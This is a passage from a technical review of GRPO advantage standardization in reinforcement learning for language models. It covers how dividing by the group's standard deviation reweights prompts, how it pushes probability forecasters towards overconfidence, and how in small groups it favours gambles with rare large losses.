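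Prospect theory's value curve also has such a switch, but it is steepest there, and the switch moves with the reference point. The arcsine curve is flattest at its switch, which always lies at a success rate of one half. A trainer can't move this switch by changing the reward values for right and wrong answers. Adding 10 to every reward also raises the group mean by 10, so the advantages stay the same, and doubling every reward doubles both the numerator and the divisor. Rewards of −1 and +1 therefore give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

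The weight on a prompt depends on the policy's current success rate there, but not on how the policy reached that rate. A prompt with a success rate of 0.3 has a weight of 2.2 whether the rate has risen from 0.1 or fallen from 0.5. So although the current success rate could look like a reference point set by the model's own performance, standardization on right-or-wrong tasks changes the objective without making the learned preferences reference-dependent.

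### Groups of practical size

The arcsine result describes very large groups, but common group sizes are 8 and 16. Bay and Yearick worked out the exact update for any size. If k of the G responses are right, the standardized update on that prompt is the vector from the average wrong response to the average right one, multiplied by the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. With mean-centred advantages, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. For groups of 8, the multipliers are:

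| Right answers out of 8 | Standardized advantage of a right answer | Multiplier, mean-centred | Multiplier, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Evenly split groups have the largest multiplier with or without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, repeats the common claim that the division gives nearly decided prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rare response in a lopsided group. When one answer in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the average size is 0.66, compared with 1 in an even split. The division does narrow the gap, raising the multiplier of a group with one right answer from 44% of an even split's to 66%.

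Small groups also limit how much weight a very hard prompt can gain. At a success rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups of 8 contain no right answer and produce no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a prompt gets only 54% of the average push that the large-group formula predicts, while a prompt at 50% gets 93%. To reach 95% of the predicted push, the hard prompt would need groups of 69 and the 50% prompt groups of 11. Under Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, the trade in the example is almost neutral with groups of 8, because the hard prompt's improvement adds 0.148 to the objective and the middling prompt's decline subtracts 0.149. The trade raises the objective only with larger groups. Implementations also add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves the objective back towards plain p.

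An unreliable checker also makes the prompts' weights more equal. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems while flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts at random. The two runs kept 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain from training with a correct checker. Standardization doesn't remove the noise's average effect exactly, because the divisor is the spread of the flipped rewards, which doesn't shrink in the same proportion as the expected reward. Hou argues that the removal is exact because flips only shrink and shift the expected reward. In a large group with 10% flips, a prompt at a 5% success rate has 1.4 times the weight of one at 50%, down from 2.3 times with a perfect checker, but the best policy on each prompt stays the same.

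The effect of the reweighting depends on how many prompts have success rates near 0% or 100%. Bay and Yearick estimated how much of the total gradient would come from problems of different difficulty, using 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset and the fraction of 64 attempts in which Llama-3.1-8B solved each one. In the large-group limit, dividing by the group's spread raises the share of the gradient from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. It lowers the share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulated run with groups of 8, the share from problems below 10% or above 90% rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

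On the same dataset, 44% of groups of 8 would contain only right or only wrong answers, so they would give no training signal with or without the division. The share would be 59% for groups of 4 and still 17% for groups of 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples replacements.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that group-relative advantages are too small for right answers to hard prompts and too large for right answers to easy ones, with or without the division. This claim covers only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, any such group of 8 has a mean of at least 12.5%, so the baseline is too high and a right answer's advantage is too small. With mean-centred advantages, the error disappears once the average also includes the empty groups. The finding is therefore compatible with the extra weight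 that the division gives hard prompts.

Bay and Yearick's simulation used no language model, only 6,000 artificial prompts with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of 8, the hardest quarter of the prompts averaged a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Each prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not reduce success on another, and both rules would eventually have solved every prompt. The run therefore shows faster learning on hard prompts but doesn't test whether the division harms performance on middling ones. Some of the gap may also come from larger steps overall, because the standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards is at most one half, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage.

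### Difficulty bias or adaptive step size

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, treat the extra weight as a flaw, which they call question-level difficulty bias. Their replacement, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the spread. It also removes GRPO's division by response length. That division reduces the penalty per token for longer wrong answers, which Liu and colleagues argue encourages long wrong answers.

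"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, which it describes as the best result for a model of that size trained directly from a base model. Wrong answers also stopped getting longer during training. Both results come from changing the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation together, and the effect on wrong answers follows from the length correction. The paper's case against dividing by the standard deviation rests mainly on its argument about weights, which the arcsine derivation confirms.

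Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret the same factor as a sensible step size. An optimizer can safely move further along a gradient when the objective has low curvature, meaning that the gradient changes slowly along the way, so the standard rule is to take steps inversely proportional to the curvature. For a simplified policy and prompts with one right answer each, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most proportional to p(1 − p). Over the distance that one standardized step covers, the bound is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the number GRPO divides by. Prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 have low curvature, so the policy can safely take larger steps on them.

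They then prove that the division gives a better guarantee on the speed of learning when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. Since the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, a mix of easy, middling and hard prompts will usually meet this condition. The proof also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so a step on one prompt leaves the others unaffected. That assumption rules out the competition between prompts that makes the difficulty bias harmful. Without that competition, optimizing the arcsine objective and optimizing average accuracy lead to the same result and differ only in speed.

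In the language models they trained, gradients were nearly orthogonal at first but became increasingly coupled. So the speed argument is strongest early in training, and the difficulty-bias argument becomes stronger later.

Their experiments do show that the division speeds up learning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned grade-school problems in groups of 8, with and without the division. The two versions performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the version with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones, and its lead later narrowed but did not disappear. These figures measure ordinary accuracy on the training problems, which mean-centred advantages aim to increase. In this run, standardized advantages increased it faster.

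The result did not hold in every setting. When Ge and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems it could mostly solve already, they found no clear difference between the methods across three runs of each. With a harder training set, dividing by the spread helped on problems from the AMC competition, but they ran that test only once per method.

Larger steps overall are unlikely to explain the gains, because these runs used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has practically no effect under AdamW if there is no penalty for leaving the reference model. A divisor shared by all prompts largely cancels for the same reason, but a separate divisor for each prompt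 changes the prompts' relative weights.

Ge and colleagues also tested a method that adapts the step size to each prompt without adopting the arcsine objective. It draws each prompt with a probability proportional to its estimated standard deviation and then applies the standardized update. A prompt with half the standard deviation gets updates twice as strong but half as often, so the average update again follows the gradient of average accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter runs where the other methods tied, this one had a small lead over training without the division, mostly early on. Part of that lead may come from no longer sampling solved prompts.

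Hou's experiments with the 1-billion-parameter model, published in October 2026, directly compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO. After 80 steps, two Dr. GRPO runs scored 0.529 and 0.544 on held-out problems, and the standard GRPO run scored 0.526. Scores for the same variant differed by up to 0.018 between random seeds, so the lead is no larger than chance variation. The methods also differ in length division, not only in division by the standard deviation. The comparison therefore can't show which reading is right, but the choice of method made little difference at this model size and training length.

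Other tests gave different results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation generally lowered final performance on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The evidence suggests that the division has a modest effect, and that whether it helps or hurts depends on the mix of prompts and the length of training.

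### What current recipes do

GRPO variants differ on whether to divide by the group's standard deviation. According to Fontana and colleagues' comparison of ten methods, DeepSeek did so in the version of GRPO behind DeepSeek-R1 but not in the version used for the later DeepSeek-V3.2. Three other variants, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO, keep the division.

Several recipes from 2026 drop the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trains models to state how sure they are, cites the difficulty bias as a reason. In its test on an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the division raised the score for faithful expression by 0.06 on average. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) drops the division for open-ended writing tasks but calls it often reasonable when answers either pass or fail.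 It objects to the division for graded scores because standardization gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, even though the differences in quality are large in the first group and small in the second. In a diagnostic run, the version without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

This loss of scale also matters when the grader is noisy. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, drops the division in the stage that teaches a model to search. With groups of 16, a single success gets a standardized advantage of +3.75 whether it beat the other responses by 1 point or by 0.1 of partial credit. If differences of 0.1 are often grading errors, the division magnifies them.

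For a driving model, small differences in reward are informative. In *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026), a path that is 0.1 metres closer to the intended one earns only about 0.02 more reward, while a difference of more than 5 metres is worth a full point. The training method divides by the group's spread so that small improvements still affect training, and it outperformed both mean-centred advantages and division by a fixed constant.

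Removing the division can also fail badly when a model is trained on several rewards at once. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Without the division, average accuracy was 29.3%, close to standard GRPO's 30.2%, but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76% to 0%. The paper's own method, which standardizes each reward separately before adding them, reached 32.8% accuracy and 81% correct format.

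A trainer can also keep the divisor but compute it over more than one prompt's responses. Liu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning usually divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All prompts in the batch then share one divisor, so hard and easy prompts gain no weight relative to the others in it. Ge and colleagues tested this version. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did worse than a separate divisor for each prompt, and in the single AMC comparison its result fell between those for separate divisors and no divisor. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* sorts samples by difficulty and uses one standard deviation for those of similar difficulty. This prevents a single group with nearly identical rewards from producing extreme advantages, and the paper reports gains on several tests of reasoning about images.

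## Language models trained to forecast uncertain events

A language model that forecasts whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month can at best give a good probability, which the trainer scores once the decision is known. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the best answer in this setting, so a model that should report 70% learns to report something close to 100%. On right-or-wrong tasks, the division changed the weights of the prompts (the arcsine objective) but not the best answer to any one prompt.

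### Scoring a probability

Let x be the reported probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common reward is the negative Brier score, −(x − y)². If the true chance is 70%, an honest report of 0.7 gets −0.21 on average, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both get −0.25, and a report of 1 gets −0.30. This reward is strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probability always gives a higher average score than any other report. The logarithmic score, which is ln x if the event happens and ln(1 − x) if it doesn't, is also strictly proper but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the event doesn't happen, a report of 0.99 gets −4.6 under the log score and −0.98 under the negative Brier score.

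When GRPO trains a forecaster, each response in a group ends in a probability, and the trainer scores every response against the same outcome. Suppose the true chance of the event is 70%, the reward is the negative Brier score, and the four responses in a group report 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The averages below weight the two outcomes by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3.

| Report | Mean-centred, event happens | Mean-centred, event doesn't | Mean-centred, average | Standardized, event happens | Standardized, event doesn't | Standardized, average |
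|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.38 |

The honest report has the highest average with mean-centred advantages, but with standardized advantages the 0.9 report, the most overconfident in the group, has the highest. This is because the four scores are close together when the event happens (a standard deviation of 0.057) and far apart when it doesn't (0.168). Before dividing by the standard deviation, the 0.9 report loses 3.6 times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does. After dividing, it loses only 1.2 times as much, and the event is more than twice as likely to happen as not.

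### The calibration experiments

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error measures departures from this. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins of forecasts, here ten, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

Bereket and Leskovec compared four ways of computing the advantage, with the log score as the reward. They first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories and drew a true rate for each category at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they trained a table of adjustable numbers that picked one of 99 reports, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on the results of a large laboratory experiment. The experimenters had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down individual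 genes, and the model had to give the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in the cell. The test questions concerned interventions absent from the training data.

| Advantage | Calibration error, artificial | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized (GRPO) | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
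| Mean-centred | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Learned baseline (PPO) | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Accuracy counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%, so it can stay the same while the probabilities become badly calibrated. In the artificial task, the standardized version ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. True rates above one half average about 0.75, so a forecast of 0.99 is about 0.24 too high on average, which accounts for the size of the calibration error.

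The model also became worse at ranking events by likelihood. A standard measure of this is the probability that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that didn't. In the artificial task, this probability was 0.75 with the division and 0.82 without it, because a model that forecasts 0.99 for both a 55% event and a 95% event can't rank one above the other. In the CRISPR task, the figures were 0.69 and 0.72.

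Clipping, which limits each batch's effect in PPO and GRPO, introduces its own bias and could also have caused the miscalibration. Bereket and Leskovec ran the artificial task with one update per batch and no clipping, then with ten updates per batch and either a normal or a very tight clipping limit. In all three runs, the calibration error was 0.239 with standardized advantages and at most 0.005 with mean-centred advantages. The CRISPR runs also left out GRPO's division by response length, so they isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which most comparisons of GRPO with Dr. GRPO do not.

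The CRISPR gap depends on when training stops. For the three well-calibrated methods, Bereket and Leskovec used the version of the model with the best validation score, which came late in training. For the standardized method, they used the version from the same late step to see how the trend continued, although its validation score had started to fall much earlier. Stopping that method at its best validation score would probably have produced a smaller gap.

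### How the division moves the target

In Ye, Zhang and colleagues' *ALPHABET* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent to search the news, a proof shows what probability the standardized update actually rewards. Suppose outcome k happens. In a large group, the divisor is then close to σ_k, the standard deviation of the scores that the policy's reports earn under outcome k. The group mean drops out on average, as baselines do. What remains is the ordinary policy gradient for scores under outcome k, divided by σ_k. Since outcome k happens with probability q_k, its scores enter the average update with weight q_k / σ_k instead of q_k. Rescaling these weights so that they add up to 1 gives

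target for outcome k = (q_k / σ_k) / Σ_j (q_j / σ_j)

where the sum runs over all outcomes, and the small constant that implementations add to the divisor is left out. The average update points in the same direction as if the trainer had used mean-centred advantages and the outcomes had these probabilities instead of their true ones. Because the score is strictly proper, the best report is then the target. It equals the truth only if the scores are equally spread under every outcome.

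For an event that either happens or doesn't, properness itself determines how unequal the spreads are. Write S₁(x) for the score of report x if the event happens and S₀(x) for its score if it doesn't. If the true chance is x, the average score must peak at report x, so its slope there must be zero:

x · S₁′(x) + (1 − x) · S₀′(x) = 0

This has to hold for every x between 0 and 1. The steepness of the two curves at x is therefore always in the ratio (1 − x) to x. For the Brier score, for example, the slopes are 2(1 − x) and −2x. If the reports in a group lie close to x, the spread of their scores is the spread of the reports times the steepness of the curve, so σ₁ and σ₀ are also in the ratio (1 − x) to x. With q as the true chance, the formula for the target becomes

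target = qx / (qx + (1 − q)(1 − x))

The result is the same for any smooth, strictly proper score. The odds of the target equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current reports.

If an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the policy already reports about 0.7, the target is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. Once the policy reports 0.845, the target becomes 0.927, and after that 0.967. The policy moves gradually rather than jumping to each target, but the target keeps moving closer to 1 as the policy approaches it. When the true chance is 0.3, the target moves towards 0 in the same way. This drift is absent only when the true chance is exactly one half.

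Raising a report slightly is like betting on the event. At x = 0.7, a proper score offers a gain of 0.3 if the event happens and a loss of 0.7 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, this bet breaks even, so training doesn't push the report either way on average. But the spreads of the group's scores under the two outcomes are also in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7, so dividing by them makes the gain and the loss equal. The bet now pays off on average, because it still wins 70% of the time, and training keeps raising the report. The scores are more widely spread when the unlikely outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the losses of overconfident reports the most when those losses should count most.

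When a policy's reports x are closely bunched, the mean-centred update is proportional to q − x, so it shrinks as the reports approach the true probability q. The standardized update is proportional to 2q − 1, which doesn't depend on x. This is the same update that a linear score would produce if it gave x when the event happens and 1 − x when it doesn't. The linear score isn't proper, because the best report under it is 1 for any event more likely than not and 0 for any event less likely than not.

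The sign of 2q − 1 depends only on which outcome is more likely, so the reports end up on the correct side of 50% but far too extreme. This is why accuracy hardly changed in the experiments. The derivation also fits the early peak in the CRISPR validation score. When Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for a policy that spread its reports evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, they found almost no bias, because the scores were equally spread under both outcomes. The bias appeared when they concentrated the policy near the true probability, and grew as they made the policy more confident. A model that starts with scattered reports could therefore first learn to forecast better and then become overconfident.

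They found a similar pattern of bias with the Brier score and conjectured that it holds for strictly proper scores in general. The derivation from the slopes supports the conjecture for events with two outcomes, at least after the reports have bunched together.

### Luck that the whole group shares

Larger groups do not remove the distortion, which still appeared in Bereket and Leskovec's calculations with groups of 1,000. Every response in a group is scored against the outcome that occurred, so a larger group only gives a better estimate of how widely scores spread under that outcome. The divisor therefore still depends on how the event turned out.

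An election or a drug trial produces one result for every response that forecasts it, and the trainer cannot run it again for each response. If every response instead took a gamble settled by its own random draw, a group of 1,000 would contain nearly the same mixture of wins and losses every time. The divisor would then be nearly constant, and dividing by it would only rescale the step. In a small group, a single rare loss could still change the divisor.

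A trainer who wants to keep scaling rewards could use one divisor for a whole batch of unrelated questions, so that no single outcome affects it much. Increasing the constant in the divisor also weakens the distortion, and Ye and colleagues show that the target approaches the truth as the constant grows. Scoring reports against a market price instead of the eventual outcome would remove the effect of luck too, but the model would learn to imitate the market, including its mistakes.

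The distortion looks more like reference dependence than anything on right-or-wrong tasks, because the other reports in the group can reverse the ranking of two reports even when the question and the scores stay the same. With a true chance of 0.7 and the Brier score, a report of 0.7 has a higher average advantage than a report of 0.8 if most of the group's reports are near 0.5. If most are near 0.7, the target is 0.845 and the report of 0.8 has the higher average advantage.

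Still, the policy does not acquire a lasting reference point, because the comparison shifts with its own reports. Wherever the policy starts, the update pushes its reports towards the same extreme, which depends on whether the event is more likely than not. The division also gives less weight to the overconfident report's occasional large loss, which is the opposite of loss aversion. The objective has therefore changed, and the policy gives up average score for reports that usually do slightly better than honest ones and sometimes do far worse. With a true chance of 0.7, a report of 0.99 earns an average log score of −1.39, while an honest report earns −0.61.

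### A test on a news-reading agent

*ALPHABET* also tests the division on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. The agent searches a news archive, reads articles published before the forecast date, and gives a probability for each possible outcome of an event from the prediction market Polymarket. Ye and colleagues trained it with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division, in groups of 16. They then tested all four versions on 230 later events at several dates, for a total of 3,188 forecasts per version. The Brier loss adds up the squared errors for all of an event's possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. Lower Brier losses and log scores closer to zero are better.

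| Reward in training | Division | Brier loss | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Both scores were worse with the division, including the one the trainer had not used as the reward. The untrained model's Brier loss on this benchmark was 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the log score and the division therefore left the model's Brier loss worse than before training and no better than that of uniform guessing.

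In the Brier-trained pair, the version with the division produced 121 invalid forecasts, and Ye and colleagues gave each one the worst possible score. These forecasts account for roughly half of the difference between 0.763 and 0.673. When the researchers compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions, the division still made both scores significantly worse. It did not significantly change how often the outcome forecast as most likely was the one that happened.

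They also split the Brier loss into parts. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Most of the added loss came from reliability. The versions trained with the division were more confident and less well calibrated, as the two-outcome derivation predicts. Each version was trained only once, so the significance tests cover variation between questions but not between training runs. The evidence is stronger because the effect appeared with both rewards.

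In the log-score runs, the trainer treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to keep rewards finite, which could also have caused overconfidence. When an event's true chance is below 0.001, this floor makes reporting 0 score slightly better than reporting the truth. But the version without the division had the same floor, so the floor can't explain the difference between the two versions.

With three or more outcomes, results other than overconfidence are possible. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is sharper than the true distribution if more likely outcomes have smaller score spreads. Otherwise, the target can be flatter, or it can move probability from one outcome to another.

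Suppose three candidates have true chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The responses in a group report values close to these and differ only in the leader's share, with the two rivals splitting the rest equally. The forecast can then be treated as a two-outcome event in which the leader wins with a true chance of 0.4. The target for the leader is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31, and each rival's target rises to 0.35, so the update flattens the forecast and moves the leader into last place. No such flattening dominated in the GLM-4.5-Air runs, although their test events had almost eight possible outcomes on average.

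The proof also assumes that all responses in a group use the same evidence. In the training runs, the agent searched for articles separately for each response, so its reports differed partly because it had found different articles. The formula describes how training pushes the agent to turn evidence into a probability, but it doesn't exactly describe the whole training run.

### What other forecasting systems do

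Developers of forecasting models had seen the problem before these proofs appeared. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with the Brier score and groups of four. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when only the division was removed. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model's reasoning described an event's likelihood as "almost zero", but its forecast was 0.000.

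Extreme forecasts are sometimes correct, so these shares alone don't measure overconfidence. But the difference is in the direction the derivation predicts. Turtel and colleagues explain it similarly: an overconfident forecast gains a little if it is correct and loses a lot if it is wrong, and the division removes this asymmetry.

In their runs, removing the division made the model begin to switch between English and Chinese and produce broken sentences. They added penalties for such output and trained on a larger set of about 100,000 questions, most of them generated by a language model. The version without the division then reached a calibration error of 0.054 and a Brier loss of 0.192, compared with 0.089 and 0.215 for the untrained model. Polymarket's prices were still better, at 0.043 and 0.151.

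Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, describes a similar choice for a larger model. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with the Brier score, groups of eight and no division. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Small groups work better here than on mathematics problems because two forecasts almost never have the same probability, so nearly every group contains a difference to learn from.

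In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues said they left out the division to preserve properness. They also left out the penalty for moving away from a reference model, because it trades forecast quality against staying close to the old policy. They trained gpt-oss-120b with five strictly proper scores, using 7,076 questions and groups of eight. All five versions had a lower calibration error than the untrained model's 0.110, ranging from 0.043 with the log score to 0.095 with a score that puts most of its weight on probabilities near one half.

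All five scores have the same best report and differ only in how strongly they correct errors in different parts of the probability range. When reports on a yes-or-no event are close together, dividing by the group's spread would remove both this difference and the incentive for honesty, because the standardized push is 2q − 1 for every smooth proper score, where q is the event's probability.

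## Dividing by the spread when payoffs are gambles with rare large losses

A forecaster's responses to a question are all scored against the same outcome. In many other tasks, chance affects each response separately, so eight attempts at a risky plan may succeed seven times and fail badly once. The failure increases the group's standard deviation, and dividing by that larger number shrinks the penalty for failing. In small groups, training can therefore favour a gamble whose average payoff is far worse than that of a safe alternative.

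### The largest advantage a group can produce

In a group of two responses, each reward is half the gap between the two rewards away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half that gap. The better response therefore gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by a million. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO with groups of two uses only which response got the higher reward, even when each response's reward is random.

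Larger groups keep some information about size, but only up to a limit. Suppose one response falls short of the group mean by d. The other G − 1 responses must then exceed the mean by d in total, and their squared deviations are smallest when they share this excess equally, which gives a sum of d²/(G − 1). The variance is therefore at least

(d² + d²/(G − 1)) / G = d² / (G − 1)

If one response's reward is a distance d from the mean of a group of G responses, the group's standard deviation is at least d/√(G − 1), so no standardized advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size. The limit is 1.73 for groups of 4, 2.65 for groups of 8 and 7.94 for groups of 64. A response reaches the limit when all the others have the same reward. If seven responses earn 0 and one earns −10, the bad one gets an advantage of −2.65, and it would get the same advantage if it earned −10,000.

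Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which lowers the limit slightly, to (G − 1)/√G. The limit also depends on what counts as a group. The training code in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) pools the rewards of single steps, up to 200 of them from four attempts, so its limit is about 14. The paper reports advantages of 5 to 9 in size, whereas standardizing four whole attempts would have limited them to 1.5.

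### A gamble that loses 9.1 on average

Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The gamble's average reward is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so a policy that maximizes average reward should avoid it.

In a group of one gamble and one safe response, the gamble scores higher nine times out of ten. Standardizing gives it an advantage of +1 when it wins and −1 when it loses, which averages 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training makes the gamble more likely. If the advantages are only mean-centred, a win counts +0.5 and a loss −50, which averages −4.55, so training makes the gamble less likely.

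Suppose four responses in a group of eight take the gamble and the other four take the safe option. The table gives the average advantage of the four gambles. The safe responses have the same average with the opposite sign.

| Gambles that lose | Chance | Mean-centred | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | +0.5 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 29.2% | −12.1 | −0.37 |
| 2 | 4.9% | −24.8 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0.4% | −37.4 | −0.77 |
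| 4 | 0.01% | −50.0 | −1.00 |
| Average | | −4.55 | +0.52 |

In the second row, the rewards are one −100, three +1s and four 0s, with a mean of −12.1 and a standard deviation of 33.2. After normalization, the losing gamble gets −2.65, the winning gambles +0.40 and the safe responses +0.37. In the first row, the standard deviation is only 0.5, so a one-point lead becomes a gap of 2. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the frequent small wins outweigh the rare disaster.

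*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the shared divisor changes the size of a prompt's update but not the relative weight of rewards within the group. This is true of each row, where safe responses do better than gambles whenever any gamble loses. The distortion comes from averaging over groups, because groups with a disaster are divided by a much larger number than groups without one.

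For groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses, the average favours the gamble no matter how many of the responses take it. Training therefore makes gambling more likely until the policy always gambles and earns −9.1 per attempt instead of 0.

The same effect occurs with payoffs between 0 and 1, because adding 100 to each original payoff and dividing by 101 leaves every standardized advantage unchanged. Training would therefore still favor an answer that scores 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise over an answer that always scores 0.99.

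### How large the group has to be

Suppose the policy picks each option half the time, so that the number of gambles varies between groups. If a group has w wins, l losses and s safe responses, the standardized advantages of all its gambles add up to

(w − 100l) · s / (G · std)

Without a loss, this equals √(w · s). With l losses, it is close to −s · √(l/(G − l)), from which the 100 has cancelled. Weighting every possible group by its probability and dividing by the average number of gambles, G/2, gives the gamble's average advantage:

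| Group size | Groups without a loss | Gamble's average standardized advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | +0.40 |
| 4 | 81% | +0.57 |
| 8 | 66% | +0.49 |
| 16 | 44% | +0.27 |
| 32 | 19% | +0.01 |
| 64 | 4% | −0.16 |
| Very large | 0% | −0.21 |

The sign changes between group sizes of 32 and 33. Beyond that, almost every group contains a loss, and the divisor varies less from group to group. In the limit, the divisor is always 21.9, so the division only rescales the step, and training follows average reward again. Vojnovic and Yun derive this limit for random rewards in general, and *SocialRL* (2026) shows that the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/G for conversations with many turns.

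How fast the bias disappears depends on the rewards. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) calculates how far, on average, the measured standard deviation falls below the true one. The main term in this shortfall grows with the fourth power of the deviations, so rare extreme rewards make it large. For the half-and-half policy, this term is about six times as large as for a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread. If the loss were ten times larger and ten times rarer, the gamble's average would hardly change, at −9.0, but the turning point would lie above 500 responses per group, compared with the 64 used in DeepSeekMath's main training run.

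Even in a large group, the result depends on how common the gamble is. When it is rare, it is usually the only gamble in its group, so a win gets an advantage of +√(G − 1) and a loss gets −√(G − 1). The gamble wins 90% of the time, so training makes it more common. With groups of 64, this continues until the policy gambles about 23% of the time, when the average push reaches zero. With groups of 32, the policy ends up gambling about half the time.

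Using a single divisor for the whole batch also avoids the problem, because one gamble's loss barely changes that divisor. *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, made this change for a different reason. When only one response in a group was correct, the group's own divisor gave that response such a large advantage that training became unstable.

### The mirrored gamble and prospect theory

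Reversing the signs of the payoffs gives a long shot that pays −1 with probability 0.9 and +100 with probability 0.1. Its average is +9.1, so a reward maximizer takes it. But every standardized advantage also changes sign, so training with small groups leads the policy to refuse it. In a group of two, the long shot loses nine times out of ten. With groups of 8, its average advantage under the half-and-half policy is −0.49.

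Dividing by the spread therefore favours options that usually do slightly better than their rivals, even if they occasionally do much worse, and disfavours options with the opposite pattern. This is a preference about skew, the lopsidedness of a distribution, rather than a general preference for risk.

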